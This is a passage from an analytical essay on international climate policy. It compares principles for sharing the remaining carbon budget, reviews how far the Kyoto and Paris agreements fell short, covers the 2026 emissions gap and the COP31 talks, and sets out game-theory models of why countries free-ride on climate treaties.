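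Posner and Sunstein doubt that this principle can justify much. Many of the people who emitted those tonnes are dead, and many Americans are immigrants or the children of immigrants. American industry also produced goods and inventions that helped people elsewhere, so a fair account would have to count those benefits as well as the harm. Hardly anyone knew about the danger until recently, so it is difficult to call the earlier emitters negligent.

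The usual reply is that Americans alive today enjoy wealth that past emissions helped to create, whether or not their grandparents lived in the country. Posner and Sunstein accept that this has some force but doubt that anyone could calculate how much each person has gained. Their point about ignorance is weaker than it looks, because a country's responsibility could start in 1990, when the IPCC published its first report. The IPCC estimates that about 42 per cent of the carbon dioxide people emitted between 1850 and 2019 came after 1989.

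How one counts responsibility can even reverse who owes whom. *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (2026) estimates the future damage that each country's current emissions will do to others and the damage it will suffer from theirs. By this measure, middle-income countries with carbon-intensive economies owe money, while the richest and poorest countries are owed it. The paper attributes this "perhaps surprising" result to two assumptions. It leaves out past emissions, and it counts a dollar of damage equally everywhere, even though losing a dollar hurts a poor person more. Giving more weight to losses in poor countries would shift the result decidedly in their favour.

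*Ability to pay* avoids arguments about the past, because a rich country can spare the money regardless of who caused the damage. The EU uses income per head to help divide its own target among its members. Developing countries like the principle, but rich countries have begun to use it against some of them, arguing that China and the Gulf states can now afford to contribute. Posner and Sunstein object that cutting emissions is a crude way to help the poor. It helps poor people in the future, who will probably be better off than poor people today, and many poor people would rather have the cash. They concede that these objections are much weaker if there is a serious risk of catastrophe and the poor would bear most of it.

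The convention's formula combines responsibility with ability to pay. Article 3 asks countries to act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", with developed countries taking the lead. Every country could sign this because it does not set how much weight each part gets or permanently define which countries count as developed. In 1992 the drafters listed the developed countries in Annex I, based on membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. China and India have tended to defend that division, while the United States and the EU have wanted one that changes as countries grow richer. The Annex I countries had 22 per cent of the world's people in 1992 and 61 per cent of historical emissions, according to Evans and Viisainen. By the end of 2024 their share of historical emissions had fallen to 52 per cent, and developing countries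 were on course to account for the majority within about six years.

Magraw writes that developing countries refused binding targets under Kyoto until the industrialised countries had shown that they would cut their own emissions, because nearly all the developing countries felt that rich countries had grown rich by causing the problem. The current American position draws on almost none of these principles. The Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* reports that the State Department rejected UNEP's 2025 assessment of countries' pledges and said that environmental agreements "must not place undue burdens on the US".

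### One carbon budget divided three ways

The carbon budget for 1.5°C is the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit before warming reaches that limit. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts it at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the present rate. UNRIC's *Climate* (2026) reports that UNEP already regards passing 1.5°C as inevitable, so it makes more sense to divide the budget for 2°C. That budget is 1,035 billion tonnes, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

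That amount gives an even chance of staying below 2°C. Governments that wanted a five-in-six chance would have only about two-thirds as much to share out, so choosing the total already involves a judgement about risk. Suppose, though, that everyone accepts 1,035 billion tonnes.

Dividing the budget in proportion to current emissions is easy. CSIRO puts China's share of the world's fossil emissions at 32 per cent, the American share at 13, India's at 8 and the EU's at 6, and each would get that share of the budget. Dividing it equally among the world's 8.2 billion people gives each person about 126 tonnes. The United States has roughly 350 million people, the EU 450 million, China 1.4 billion and India 1.46 billion.

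*Equal cumulative emissions per head* also counts past emissions. Evans (2026) calculates in *World's biggest historic polluter* that people emitted 2,651 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2025. Adding the 1,035 billion still available makes 3,686 billion, or about 450 tonnes for each person alive today. A country's allowance is its population times 450 tonnes, minus what it has already emitted. The United States' share would be about 157 billion tonnes, but it has emitted 542 billion, so its allowance is minus 385 billion. China has emitted 336 billion and the EU about 310 billion. India has emitted about 90 billion, judging by Evans's finding that Americans have emitted 25 times as much per head as Indians.

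| Allowance in billions of tonnes, to the nearest five | By current emissions | By population | By equal cumulative emissions per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 135 | 45 | −385 |
| European Union | 60 | 55 | −110 |
| China | 330 | 175 | 295 |
| India | 85 | 185 | 565 |

The American allowance varies by 520 billion tonnes across its row, which is half of what the world has left to emit. A country with a negative allowance would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air or pay others for their unused shares. India's allowance is almost seven times as large under the historical rule as under current shares. The EU's allowance is nearly the same whether it is based on current emissions or population, because the EU's emissions per person are close to the world average. Pollution Online's *Six Of The 16 Major Emitters Reduced Their Emissions In 2025* (2026) puts European greenhouse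 gas emissions at 7.1 tonnes a head, compared with 6.6 for the world.

China is the exception because it has long appealed to historical responsibility, although it would do best under a rule based on current emissions. Its position made more sense in 1992, when its historical emissions were only 41 per cent of the EU's. They have since overtaken the EU's, and each further year of high emissions makes the historical rule less favourable to China.

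Under current shares, tightening the temperature limit from 2°C to 1.5°C would reduce the American allowance from 135 billion tonnes to about 20 billion, a much smaller cut than the United States would face if the principle changed. The choice of principle would also matter much more than the tighter limit for the EU and India. For China, the tighter limit would matter at least as much as the principle.

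These numbers are rough. The budget covers deforestation, but the current shares count only fossil emissions, and the historical totals stop at the end of 2025. The totals also depend on which emissions are counted and which country they are assigned to. The Guardian's *Historical cumulative fossil CO2 emissions since 1850* (2026) leaves out land use and gives 435 billion tonnes for the United States, 285 billion for China and 66 billion for India. Other analysts assign emissions to the country that imports the goods, or a colony's emissions to the country that ruled it. None of these choices would bring the United States close to a positive allowance under the historical rule.

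Published studies support this. *Climate Fairness and Growth* applies the historical rule to the 1.5°C budget for 162 countries, using data from 1950 onward, and finds strongly negative allowances for most advanced economies. *Interpretation of equity principles* tries three readings of fairness and finds that 44 or 45 of 51 developed countries have nothing left to emit between 2021 and 2050. Some richer countries, like poorer ones, do have room to emit that high emitters would have to make up for. Utrecht University's *Countries' carbon budget math is broken* describes a 2025 study in which the countries that need to do more include China and Russia as well as the G7, a group of seven rich democracies.

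A fair division can still be unworkable, however. *Climate Fairness and Growth* also finds that many developing countries would exceed their own allowances if they grew rich the way today's rich countries did. If the countries with allowances to spare gave up all of the excess, they would cover only 17 per cent of what the others lacked. Rich countries therefore could not buy enough to offset their negative allowances, and would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air on an enormous scale or miss the temperature limit. This gives them a reason to resist the historical rule even if it is fair.

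### The figures that governments removed in 2014

In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve, line by line, the summary of the IPCC's report on cutting emissions. The scientists had sorted countries into the World Bank's income groups, and their figures showed emissions growing fastest in the upper-middle-income group, which by then included China. Developing countries objected. Talks on what became the Paris Agreement were under way, and such a chart could help replace the 1992 list with one that required more of them. The delegates could not agree on a version, and the final summary left out all three figures that Mach and colleagues counted as sorting countries by region or income.

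At the same session, the governments approved the finding that the world's total emissions had grown faster between 2000 and 2010 than over the previous three decades. They were also willing to accept the breakdown by income group in the full report, a long document that few ministers would read, but not to include it in the summary.

The journal *Science* published three responses that July, all by people who had worked on the report. In *Getting Serious About Categorizing Countries*, David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi regretted the loss. They thought policymakers needed to see how emissions differed between kinds of country, and wanted researchers to develop better categories than the ones diplomats had inherited from 1992. In *Political Implications of Data Presentation*, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha were more sympathetic to the objectors. In their view,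 a choice of categories can favour one side even when every number is correct, and those writing the report should have foreseen the trouble and presented the data in more than one way.

Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, and his colleague Jan Minx took a third position in *Mapmakers and Navigators, Facts and Values*. They compared scientists to mapmakers, who chart the possible routes, and governments to navigators, who choose among them. Facts and values are hard to separate in this kind of research, so they expected some conflict over the maps, but they still thought it worthwhile for governments to approve the summary.

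The carbon budget example supports Dubash and his colleagues on one point. A chart of recent growth makes China look like the main problem, while a chart of emissions per head since 1850 makes it look like the United States, and both can be accurate. But if the choice of categories had been the only difficulty, delegates could have asked for a second chart. They removed the regional groupings too, which suggests that some of them did not want the summary to include any chart that let readers work out who should act. The deadline may also have played a part, because delegates had less than a week and deleting a figure is much quicker than agreeing on two.

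## How far Kyoto and Paris fell short of the findings

In its first report, published in 1990, the IPCC calculated that people would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by more than 60 per cent immediately to stop its concentration in the air from rising. Seven years later, at Kyoto, the industrialised countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5 per cent by 2008–2012. Developing countries promised no cuts. Kyoto's supporters always described it as a first step, but the cuts were small, and the United States, then the largest emitter, refused to ratify it.

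### What Kyoto required

The treaty covered six greenhouse gases. Each country's target limited its average yearly emissions from 2008 to 2012 relative to its 1990 emissions.

| Country or group | Target for 2008–2012, compared with 1990 |
|---|---|
| European Union (then 15 members) | −8% |
| United States | −7% |
| Japan, Canada | −6% |
| Russia, Ukraine, New Zealand | No change |
| Norway | +1% |
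| Australia | +8% |
| Iceland | +10% |

Delegates reached these numbers by bargaining, without a formula. Australia held out for an increase and a clause crediting it for a recent fall in land clearing. The EU's members divided their joint cut among themselves, so that Germany had to cut by 21 per cent while Portugal could emit 27 per cent more.

A country that was going to miss its target could still comply by buying allowances from a country with some to spare, or by paying for projects that cut emissions elsewhere, including in developing countries. Economists liked these "flexibility mechanisms" because they let countries start with the cheapest cuts.

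Trading caused trouble because some countries had spare allowances they had done nothing to earn. Russia's target was 100 per cent of its 1990 emissions, but by the Kyoto conference the collapse of Soviet industry had already cut its emissions to about 70 per cent of that level. If they stayed there, Russia would have spare allowances each year equal to about 30 per cent of its 1990 emissions, or about a year and a half's worth over the whole period. It could sell these to Japan, for example, which could then emit more and still meet its target. Neither country would have cut anything because of the treaty. Critics called such allowances "hot air".

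Other governments accepted this because they wanted Russia to join, and after the United States dropped out they needed it to. Kyoto could enter into force only once countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of the industrialised countries' 1990 emissions had ratified it. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent and Russia for about 17, so the remaining countries could not reach the threshold without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, and the treaty took effect the following February.

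### The Senate's two conditions

On 25 July 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution that set two conditions for signing any new climate treaty. A treaty that bound rich countries also had to contain "new specific scheduled commitments to limit or reduce greenhouse gas emissions" for developing countries, "within the same compliance period". It also must not result in "serious harm to the economy of the United States". The resolution had no legal force, but a president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, so the Clinton administration could expect the Senate to reject one that didn't meet the conditions. The administration signed Kyoto in 1998 and never asked the Senate to approve it.

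One condition concerns who cuts emissions and the other concerns cost. Neither disputes the science, and a Senate that thought the danger imaginary would have had little reason to demand that more countries act on it. Some senators did doubt the science, though. The two main sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia who took the threat of warming seriously, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska who thought the science unsettled. Both could support the resolution because it did not require them to agree about the danger.

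At the first climate COP, in Berlin in 1995, governments including the American one had agreed that the coming protocol would contain no new commitments for developing countries. The administration therefore went to Kyoto having already agreed to leave out the commitments that the Senate insisted on.

George W. Bush repeated both of the Senate's objections in the March 2001 letter that Sunstein quotes. He complained that Kyoto exempted 80 per cent of the world, including China and India, and that it would harm the economy. He also mentioned that scientific knowledge was incomplete. The White House then asked the National Academy of Sciences about the science, and the academy answered in June that the planet was warming and that human activities were probably causing most of it. In a speech a few days later, Bush cited the academy's report and still called Kyoto "fatally flawed". If scientific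 doubt had been his main reason for rejecting the treaty, the academy's answer would probably have made more difference.

### What Kyoto would have cost Americans

Sunstein thinks any American president would have had trouble with Kyoto, because officials of both parties believed the country would pay far more than it gained. He reproduces estimates from William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer's book *Warming the World* (2000).

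| Kyoto's effect on the United States | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Benefits | 12 |
| Costs | 325 |
| Net | −313 |

Nordhaus and Boyer added up many decades of costs and benefits and discounted them to the present. The loss of $325 billion is less alarming than it looks, because it covers all those decades and is still less than a twentieth of what the American economy produced in 1997 alone. They also calculated that the treaty would have reduced global warming by only about 0.03°C by 2100.

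The benefit figure measures what Americans would gain from avoiding three hundredths of a degree of warming, not the total cost of climate change to them. It would therefore be small even if climate change were a catastrophe. The Kyoto Protocol would have achieved so little partly because it left out the countries whose emissions were growing fastest, an omission the Senate objected to.

Other economists disputed both the costs and the benefits in the table. In 1998 Janet Yellen, who then chaired Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, told Congress that Kyoto might cost only $7 billion to $12 billion a year. She assumed that the United States could buy allowances freely abroad and that major developing countries would join the trading, which they had not agreed to do. Sunstein notes that such low estimates failed to convince many people even within the executive branch. On the benefits,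 he cites Frank Ackerman and Ian Finlayson, who argued that the prominent studies understated the harm that lower emissions would prevent. He also cites the Stern review, which warned that 3°C of warming could kill between one and three million people through malnutrition. Estimates of the benefits also depend heavily on the discount rate.

The 0.03°C figure also depends on assumptions about the years after 2012, when the targets ran out. Nordhaus and Boyer assumed that the same countries would keep to the same limits and that nobody else would join. The figure would be much larger if Kyoto were expected to lead to a series of stricter and broader treaties, a possibility Sunstein sets aside in a footnote. In 1998, the climate scientist Tom Wigley tried several assumptions about later cuts and found a larger effect than Nordhaus and Boyer did, but still a small one.

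Sunstein claims only that American officials believed Kyoto was a bad deal and that this belief explains what they did. He does not vouch for any of these figures. His claim is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it because the Senate voted three years before *Warming the World* came out. Senators in 1997 were relying on cruder forecasts of job losses and higher energy prices, many of them from industries that opposed the treaty.

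### Who kept their promises

In 2007 Sunstein wrote that numerous countries were not complying with Kyoto, and he expected widespread noncompliance. The targets did not apply until 2008, so no country could have missed one yet, but emissions in several countries were well above the level they had promised to reach.

His forecast was wrong. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment*, examined the final data for the 36 countries that took part fully. Only nine had emitted more than their targets allowed: Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Their combined excess was about 1 per cent of the yearly emissions that the treaty capped. All nine covered their excess with allowances or credits from abroad, so all 36 countries complied.

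Sunstein's reasoning holds up better than his forecast. He expected governments to break promises that cost them more than they gained, but this promise turned out to be cheap for most of them to keep. The 36 countries beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, and Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion of that to hot air from Russia and its former allies. The financial crisis of 2008 had also shut down factories just as the targets began to apply. Without the hot air, the group would have met its target only narrowly. If the United States and Canada had taken part with their actual emissions, the margin would have been about a billion tonnes smaller, and the group would have needed the hot air to comply.

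The countries that would have found Kyoto expensive stayed out or left. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but they were far above that level when it announced its withdrawal in 2011. Its environment minister said that complying would have cost 14 billion Canadian dollars, mostly to buy allowances from other countries.

Governments largely kept their Kyoto promises, but this made little difference to total global emissions. Global greenhouse gas emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). A second round of Kyoto targets, for 2013 to 2020, covered only about 15 per cent of the world's emissions, because Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined to take on new targets. Governments ratified this round so slowly that it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day it expired.

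### How Paris left the shares open

Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own pledge, called a *nationally determined contribution* (NDC). The agreement does not tie any individual country's pledge to the governments' shared goal of holding warming well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C.

The agreement's requirements are mostly procedural. A country must submit a new pledge every five years, and each pledge is supposed to go further than the last, but the country has no legal duty to achieve what it pledged. It must also report on its emissions and progress so that experts and other governments can review them. Every five years, starting in 2023, governments assess their collective progress without singling out any country. A committee can look into a country's failure to submit a pledge or a report, but Article 15 requires the committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

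American negotiators had the Senate in mind throughout. On the last day in Paris, they noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" take the lead by setting targets for their whole economies. They thought such a binding duty would require President Obama to seek the Senate's consent, which he was certain not to get. After a tense delay, an official read out a list of minor corrections, including a change from "shall" to "should". Obama joined the agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote.

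The design also suited governments with incompatible ideas about fairness. In their pledges for 2030, the EU promised to cut its emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels, China said its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and India promised to emit less for each unit of economic output. None of them had to accept another's way of measuring a fair share. Many poorer countries submitted pledges in two parts, an unconditional part that they would carry out themselves and a conditional part that depended on money or technology from abroad.

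The governments that adopted the Paris Agreement knew that their pledges did not add up to its goal. In the accompanying decision, they noted "with concern" that the pledges would lead to emissions of 55 billion tonnes in 2030, when keeping warming below 2°C called for 40 billion. They had accepted the scientists' estimate of what was necessary but had not agreed to do it.

### Whether self-written pledges were a good idea

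The best argument for Paris is that the alternative was probably no agreement, or another one like Kyoto. Negotiators had spent two decades without agreeing on each country's share of the cuts. Under Paris, almost every country made a pledge, including China and India, which had refused targets before. Supporters also hoped that governments would promise more in the next round as they found that cuts were cheaper than they had feared and saw others making them too. A government may also feel more committed to a pledge it wrote itself than to a target it had to accept in negotiations.

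There is some evidence that the Paris Agreement has reduced projected warming. When governments adopted it, their policies put the world on course for 3 to 3.5°C of warming by the end of the century. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* reports that UNEP's projection had fallen to 2.8°C by 2025, and that UNEP gives the agreement some of the credit for this and for the growth of renewable power. UNEP also finds that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts of 2015. It is difficult to tell how much of this is due to the agreement, because the price of clean energy was falling anyway.

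The improvement has also been less steady than the projections suggest. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) puts warming under current policies at 2.8°C, down from 3.1°C a year earlier, but attributes part of the drop to changes in its methods. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment of government policies, finds that climate action as a whole has stalled for five years, as retreats in some countries have cancelled advances in others.

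Critics object that a system without penalties rewards caution. Governments have missed even the deadlines, which take almost no effort to meet. They were supposed to submit pledges for 2035 by February 2025, but NewClimate Institute's *The Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) counts only 60 countries, covering 63 per cent of the world's emissions, that had submitted or announced one by the end of September. Only 13 countries, with less than 1 per cent of emissions in total, had strengthened their pledges for 2030. More than a year and a half after the deadline, about a third of countries still had no new pledge. Inger Andersen, the head of UNEP, said in 2025 that nations had had three chances to deliver on Paris and had "landed off target" each time, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*.

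Reviewing countries against their own pledges can also make a government that promises little look more successful than one that promises a lot and achieves most of it. Joeri Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who helped to write UNEP's latest report, points out that the countries on track to meet their targets have typically set weak ones, often well above the emissions they were already heading for. Russia's Kyoto target was weak in much the same way, although a country can't sell the surplus from an easy Paris pledge as simply.

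These criticisms are fair, but they don't show that a stricter treaty would have done better. Kyoto had binding targets and a penalty for missing them, and the countries that expected to face the penalty did not stay. After three rounds of pledges, the hope that they would strengthen each other looks weaker than it did in 2015, but the claim that Paris was the most governments would accept looks about as strong as ever.

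### The emissions gap in 2026

Every year UNEP measures the *emissions gap*, the difference between emissions under countries' pledges and the emissions that would meet the temperature goals. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces much of the executive summary that UNEP published on 21 October 2026. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, weighted by their warming effect, and UNEP measures the necessary cuts from that level.

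| Cut in global emissions from 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for the lowest path back to 1.5°C that is still possible | 18% | 45% |
| Needed to keep warming below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Pledged, if every country does all it has promised | 5–8% | 11–15% |

At best, the pledges would deliver a third of the cuts needed by 2035 for the 1.5°C path. Even if countries also carry out their conditional pledges, emissions in 2035 would exceed the 2°C path by 6 billion tonnes and the 1.5°C path by 16 billion tonnes, more than a quarter of what the world emits now.

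The gap for 1.5°C is smaller than it used to be because UNEP now measures it against a different path. Rogelj sums up the result as "a smaller gap but a worse future". Until 2025 UNEP compared pledges with paths in which emissions started to fall around 2020. Emissions did not fall, and UNEP has now concluded that the world can no longer keep to 1.5°C, even allowing for a temporary excess of less than 0.1°C. Its new path starts in 2025, lets warming peak at 1.7 or 1.8°C and brings it back to 1.5°C by 2100 with roughly even odds. Measured against the old path, the gap in 2035 would be 25 billion tonnes, nine billion of which UNEP considers impossible to recover (Jendrischik 2026, *Emissions Gap Report 2026*).

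The new path is more demanding, even though its peak is higher. Emissions would have to fall by an average of 5.7 per cent a year until 2035, compared with 5 per cent on the old path. People would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, roughly eight years of emissions at the present rate, and UNEP is unsure whether they can. *Five Facts You Need To Know From The U.N.'s Major Emissions Gap* (Shah, 2026) quotes Anne Olhoff, one of the UNEP report's authors: "We've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions and now we're facing the consequences." Waiting longer will raise the peak again. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports UNEP's estimate that every five years of emissions at today's level adds about 0.1°C.

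*World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reports that warming will reach 2.6°C by 2100 if governments keep their pledges in full, and 2.8°C under current policies. Jendrischik notes that UNEP's figures are levels that warming has a 66 per cent chance of staying below, so under current policies there is about a one in three chance that it will exceed 2.8°C, and a one in ten chance that it will exceed 3.4°C. In 2025 UNEP put warming under full pledges at 2.3 to 2.5°C and warned that the American withdrawal from Paris would add about 0.1°C. Rogelj blames the worse outlook mainly on the reversal of climate policies in the United States.

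### COP31 in Antalya

Governments met in Antalya less than three weeks after UNEP published these figures. They talked for longer than at any previous climate COP but failed to agree on an overall statement. Turkey and Australia, which shared the presidency, proposed an "Antalya pact", but the EU, the UK and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). COPs take decisions by consensus because the parties have never agreed on rules for voting, so these objections blocked the pact.

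From the EU's point of view, the pact was not worth having because it contained no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. Every government had agreed to move away from them at COP28 in Dubai three years earlier, and accepting a weaker text in Antalya would have suggested that this promise no longer mattered much.

Many developing countries instead criticised the lack of progress on climate finance, and were unhappy that the conference could not decide on a proposed target of $120 billion for *adaptation*, which means coping with warming that is already happening or on its way. A government rebuilding roads and hospitals after a flood gets little from a sentence about fossil fuels unless somebody also pays for the rebuilding. A poor country that depends on coal can reasonably ask who will finance the power stations meant to replace it.

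The two accounts are less opposed than they sound. The rejected text was vague on finance as well as on fossil fuels, and some of the countries that joined the EU in refusing it are poor and need the money. Neither side was disputing the danger. The EU wanted a clearer commitment on what to do, and the critics from developing countries wanted one on who would pay.

The conference did adopt many smaller decisions, most of them limited or procedural, including one on a new mechanism to help workers and communities through the change to clean energy and one on support for countries hit by climate disasters. Countries made other progress outside the formal talks, where no one could veto it. About 80 signed up to a global target of getting 35 per cent of final energy from electricity by 2035, and growing groups backed "roadmaps" for moving away from fossil fuels. Voluntary groups like these can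 act quickly because only willing countries join, but this also means they do not bind the countries that most need to change. Simon Stiell, who heads the UN's climate secretariat, spoke of his "deep disappointment" and said there was scope to reform the process.

### Disagreement or broken promises

The evidence for 2030 suggests that the world is missing its goals mostly because governments promised too little, and less because they are failing to keep their promises. The Mail & Guardian reported from UNEP's 2025 report that the G20, a group of large economies, was on course to miss its 2030 pledges by 2 to 4 billion tonnes. Even if every country kept its unconditional pledge, global emissions would still be 12 billion tonnes too high for 2°C and 20 billion for 1.5°C. Weak pledges therefore accounted for at least three times as much of the shortfall as the failure to keep them.

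Many governments have also promised to bring their emissions down to *net zero*, the point at which they remove as much from the air as they put in, usually by 2050 or later. Under current policies, Climate Action Tracker expects 2.7°C of warming in 2100, which is 1.2°C above the 1.5°C limit. Meeting every target for 2030 and 2035 would reduce this by only 0.1°C. Meeting all the net-zero promises as well would reduce it by a further 0.7°C, to 1.9°C, which is still 0.4°C above the limit.

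By this measure, governments have promised two thirds of what is missing but have yet to put it into policy. It would be unfair to call a promise for 2050 broken in 2026, but it is easy to make a promise that a later government will have to keep, and the targets due soonest contribute the least to closing the gap. If governments had agreed on their shares, they would presumably have put more of the emissions cuts into their 2035 targets. In their net-zero promises, they seem instead to have agreed on where everyone should end up and put off the argument about who goes first.

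Some governments also pledge little for reasons unrelated to fairness, such as not wanting to be seen missing a target or having few officials who can plan a power grid. Money explains less than the quarrel in Antalya might suggest. Adding the conditional pledges, which poorer countries would carry out if others paid, reduces the 2030 gap by only about 2 billion tonnes. That figure probably underestimates what money could do, since a country has little reason to work out an expensive plan when it doubts that anyone will finance it.

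For the United States, disagreement can hardly be separated from broken promises. In 2021 President Biden pledged to cut American emissions to about half their 2005 level by 2030. UNEP, in its 2025 edition, expected recent policy reversals to add a billion tonnes to the country's emissions by the end of the decade. On paper this is a broken promise, but the administration that broke it had never accepted it. Its complaints about the cost to Americans and the easy terms for other countries are close to the ones the Senate made in 1997. That disagreement kept the United States out of the Kyoto treaty altogether. The Paris agreement is much easier to join and to leave, and the country joined in 2016, left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in 2026.

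## Why countries that agree on a danger still hold back

A government can accept that a danger is real, think a proposed treaty is fair and expect its country to gain from it, yet still prefer to stay out. If other countries sign and cut their emissions, its people share the benefit without paying for it, which is called *free riding*. Within a country, governments usually solve this problem by compulsion, as when they tax people to pay for street lamps.

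Nobody can compel governments in the same way. An injured country can take a treaty-breaker to the International Court of Justice, but the offender does not have to defend itself there or accept the punishment if it loses, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. A treaty therefore has to be *self-enforcing*, which means that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett reached a discouraging conclusion about how much such a treaty could achieve.

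### Ten countries and one treaty

Karp and Simon (2012) set out the simplest version of Barrett's model in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*. Suppose ten identical countries all accept the danger, and each can make one cut in its emissions. A cut gives every country, including the one that makes it, a benefit of, say, $1 billion, and costs the country that makes it $5.5 billion.

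A country acting alone would pay 5.5 to gain 1, so nobody cuts. If all ten cut, each pays 5.5, gains 10 and ends up 4.5 better off. But then any one could drop out, save the 5.5 and lose only the 1 its own cut brought it. It would earn 9 while the other nine earned 3.5 each. Game theorists call this a *prisoners' dilemma*, in which each player does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if everyone cooperated.

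Some of the countries could form a treaty and do whatever is best for the members as a group. If five joined, they would not cut, because each would pay 5.5 for a benefit of 5. If six joined, they would cut, because each would pay 5.5 for a benefit of 6, a net gain of 0.5. The four countries outside the treaty would pay nothing and gain 6 each.

No country has a reason to change this arrangement. If one of the six left, the other five would stop cutting and the country that left would lose its 0.5. If one of the four outsiders joined, there would be a seventh cut, but the newcomer's earnings would fall from 6 to 1.5. Together the ten countries earn 27, when they could earn 45 if all of them cut.

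The model predicts how many countries join but not which ones. Since every country would rather be one of the four outsiders, they could spend years arguing over who has to join, even if they agreed completely about the danger. Russia was in a position similar to the sixth member's in 2004, when Kyoto could not take effect without it.

### What happens when the remedy gets cheaper

In this model, fewer countries join the treaty as cuts become cheaper, until cuts are so cheap that no treaty is necessary.

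| Cost of a cut | Countries that cut | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | All ten earn | All ten could earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 10, by treaty | 0.5 | no outsiders | 5 | 5 |
| 5.5 | 6, by treaty | 0.5 | 6 | 27 | 45 |
| 2.5 | 3, by treaty | 0.5 | 3 | 22.5 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 10, without a treaty | no treaty | no treaty | 95 | 95 |

If a cut costs 2.5, a treaty with three members is enough to make cutting worthwhile for them. A fourth country would earn 1.5 inside the treaty and 3 outside, so it stays out. The ten countries end up slightly poorer than when cuts cost more than twice as much, because so few of them now cut. If a cut costs less than 1, each country gains from its own cut whatever the others do, so they all cut without a treaty.

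Making a remedy somewhat cheaper therefore does not necessarily bring more countries into a treaty. In the table, the treaty loses three members when the cost falls from 5.5 to 2.5, but every country acts when it falls further to 0.5. A treaty can attract all ten countries when cuts are very expensive, but only because it achieves so little that a single departure would make it pointless. In a different version of the game, Barrett (1999) found that a self-enforcing treaty could sustain cooperation among about 200 countries only when the gains from cooperating were small.

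These results depend on strong assumptions. The countries are identical, decide once and care only about their own earnings. Each can make only one cut, and every cut is worth as much as the one before. Members also reconsider whenever one of them leaves, which holds the treaty of six together. Real governments are less ready to abandon a treaty when a member leaves. The others carried on after the United States abandoned Kyoto, although Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, notes that Canada and Japan first insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests and land.

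Karp and Simon think other economists have been too pessimistic, and they show that the right kind of cost reduction can support a treaty of any size. In their model, each country chooses how much to cut. A country that joins has to cut more than it would by itself, but it benefits because the other members respond by cutting more too. With the cost curves economists usually assume, this response is weak and the treaty never has more than three members. But if a new technology makes deep cuts barely affordable, members adopt it once enough of them share the benefit. The country that brings membership to that point prompts the others to make deep cuts, so it gains by joining.

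Harstad notes in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that the average environmental treaty has 25 members, which is hard to explain with Barrett's theory. His explanation is that treaties usually limit emissions but let each country decide how much to invest in clean technology. A country with plenty of clean technology can expect the others to demand deeper cuts from it at the next negotiation, so it invests little if that negotiation is close. When a country stays out, the members sign only a short treaty, hoping it will join the next one. They invest less in the meantime, so the country that stayed out gains less from free-riding.

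Either argument could explain a large treaty that achieves a lot, but many large treaties don't need explaining this way because they require very little. Barrett calls compliance with the climate convention "perfect", but complying is easy because the convention doesn't require any country to cut emissions.

### Penalties and payments

With the cost back at 5.5, an outsider that joins the treaty of six gains only an extra 1, so joining leaves it 4.5 worse off. A penalty of more than 4.5 on outsiders would make joining the better choice. If all ten countries joined, each would have a net gain of 4.5 and none would face the penalty. The ozone treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members worked this way.

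The threat must be believable. Barrett (2008) gives an example from the World Trade Organization, which ruled against tariffs that the United States had imposed on steel in 2002. The EU prepared tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus, to take effect less than a year before a presidential election, and President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the EU had to use its own. The EU could aim its tariffs at the United States alone, but if it retaliated against a climate free rider by emitting more, it would harm every country, including its own members. That is why most proposals for enforcing climate treaties rely on trade.

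One option is to tax imports according to the emissions released in making them. This would prevent *leakage*, the movement of polluting industry to countries without limits, but a country could still free ride on everything it made and used at home. *Earth stewardship* describes Nordhaus's alternative, a climate "club" whose members give each other trade benefits that outsiders do not get. Withholding these benefits can be a blunt penalty because its purpose is to make countries join, but Barrett warns that more severe threats are usually less credible. A country that thinks the treaty unfair may also retaliate, which could start a trade war.

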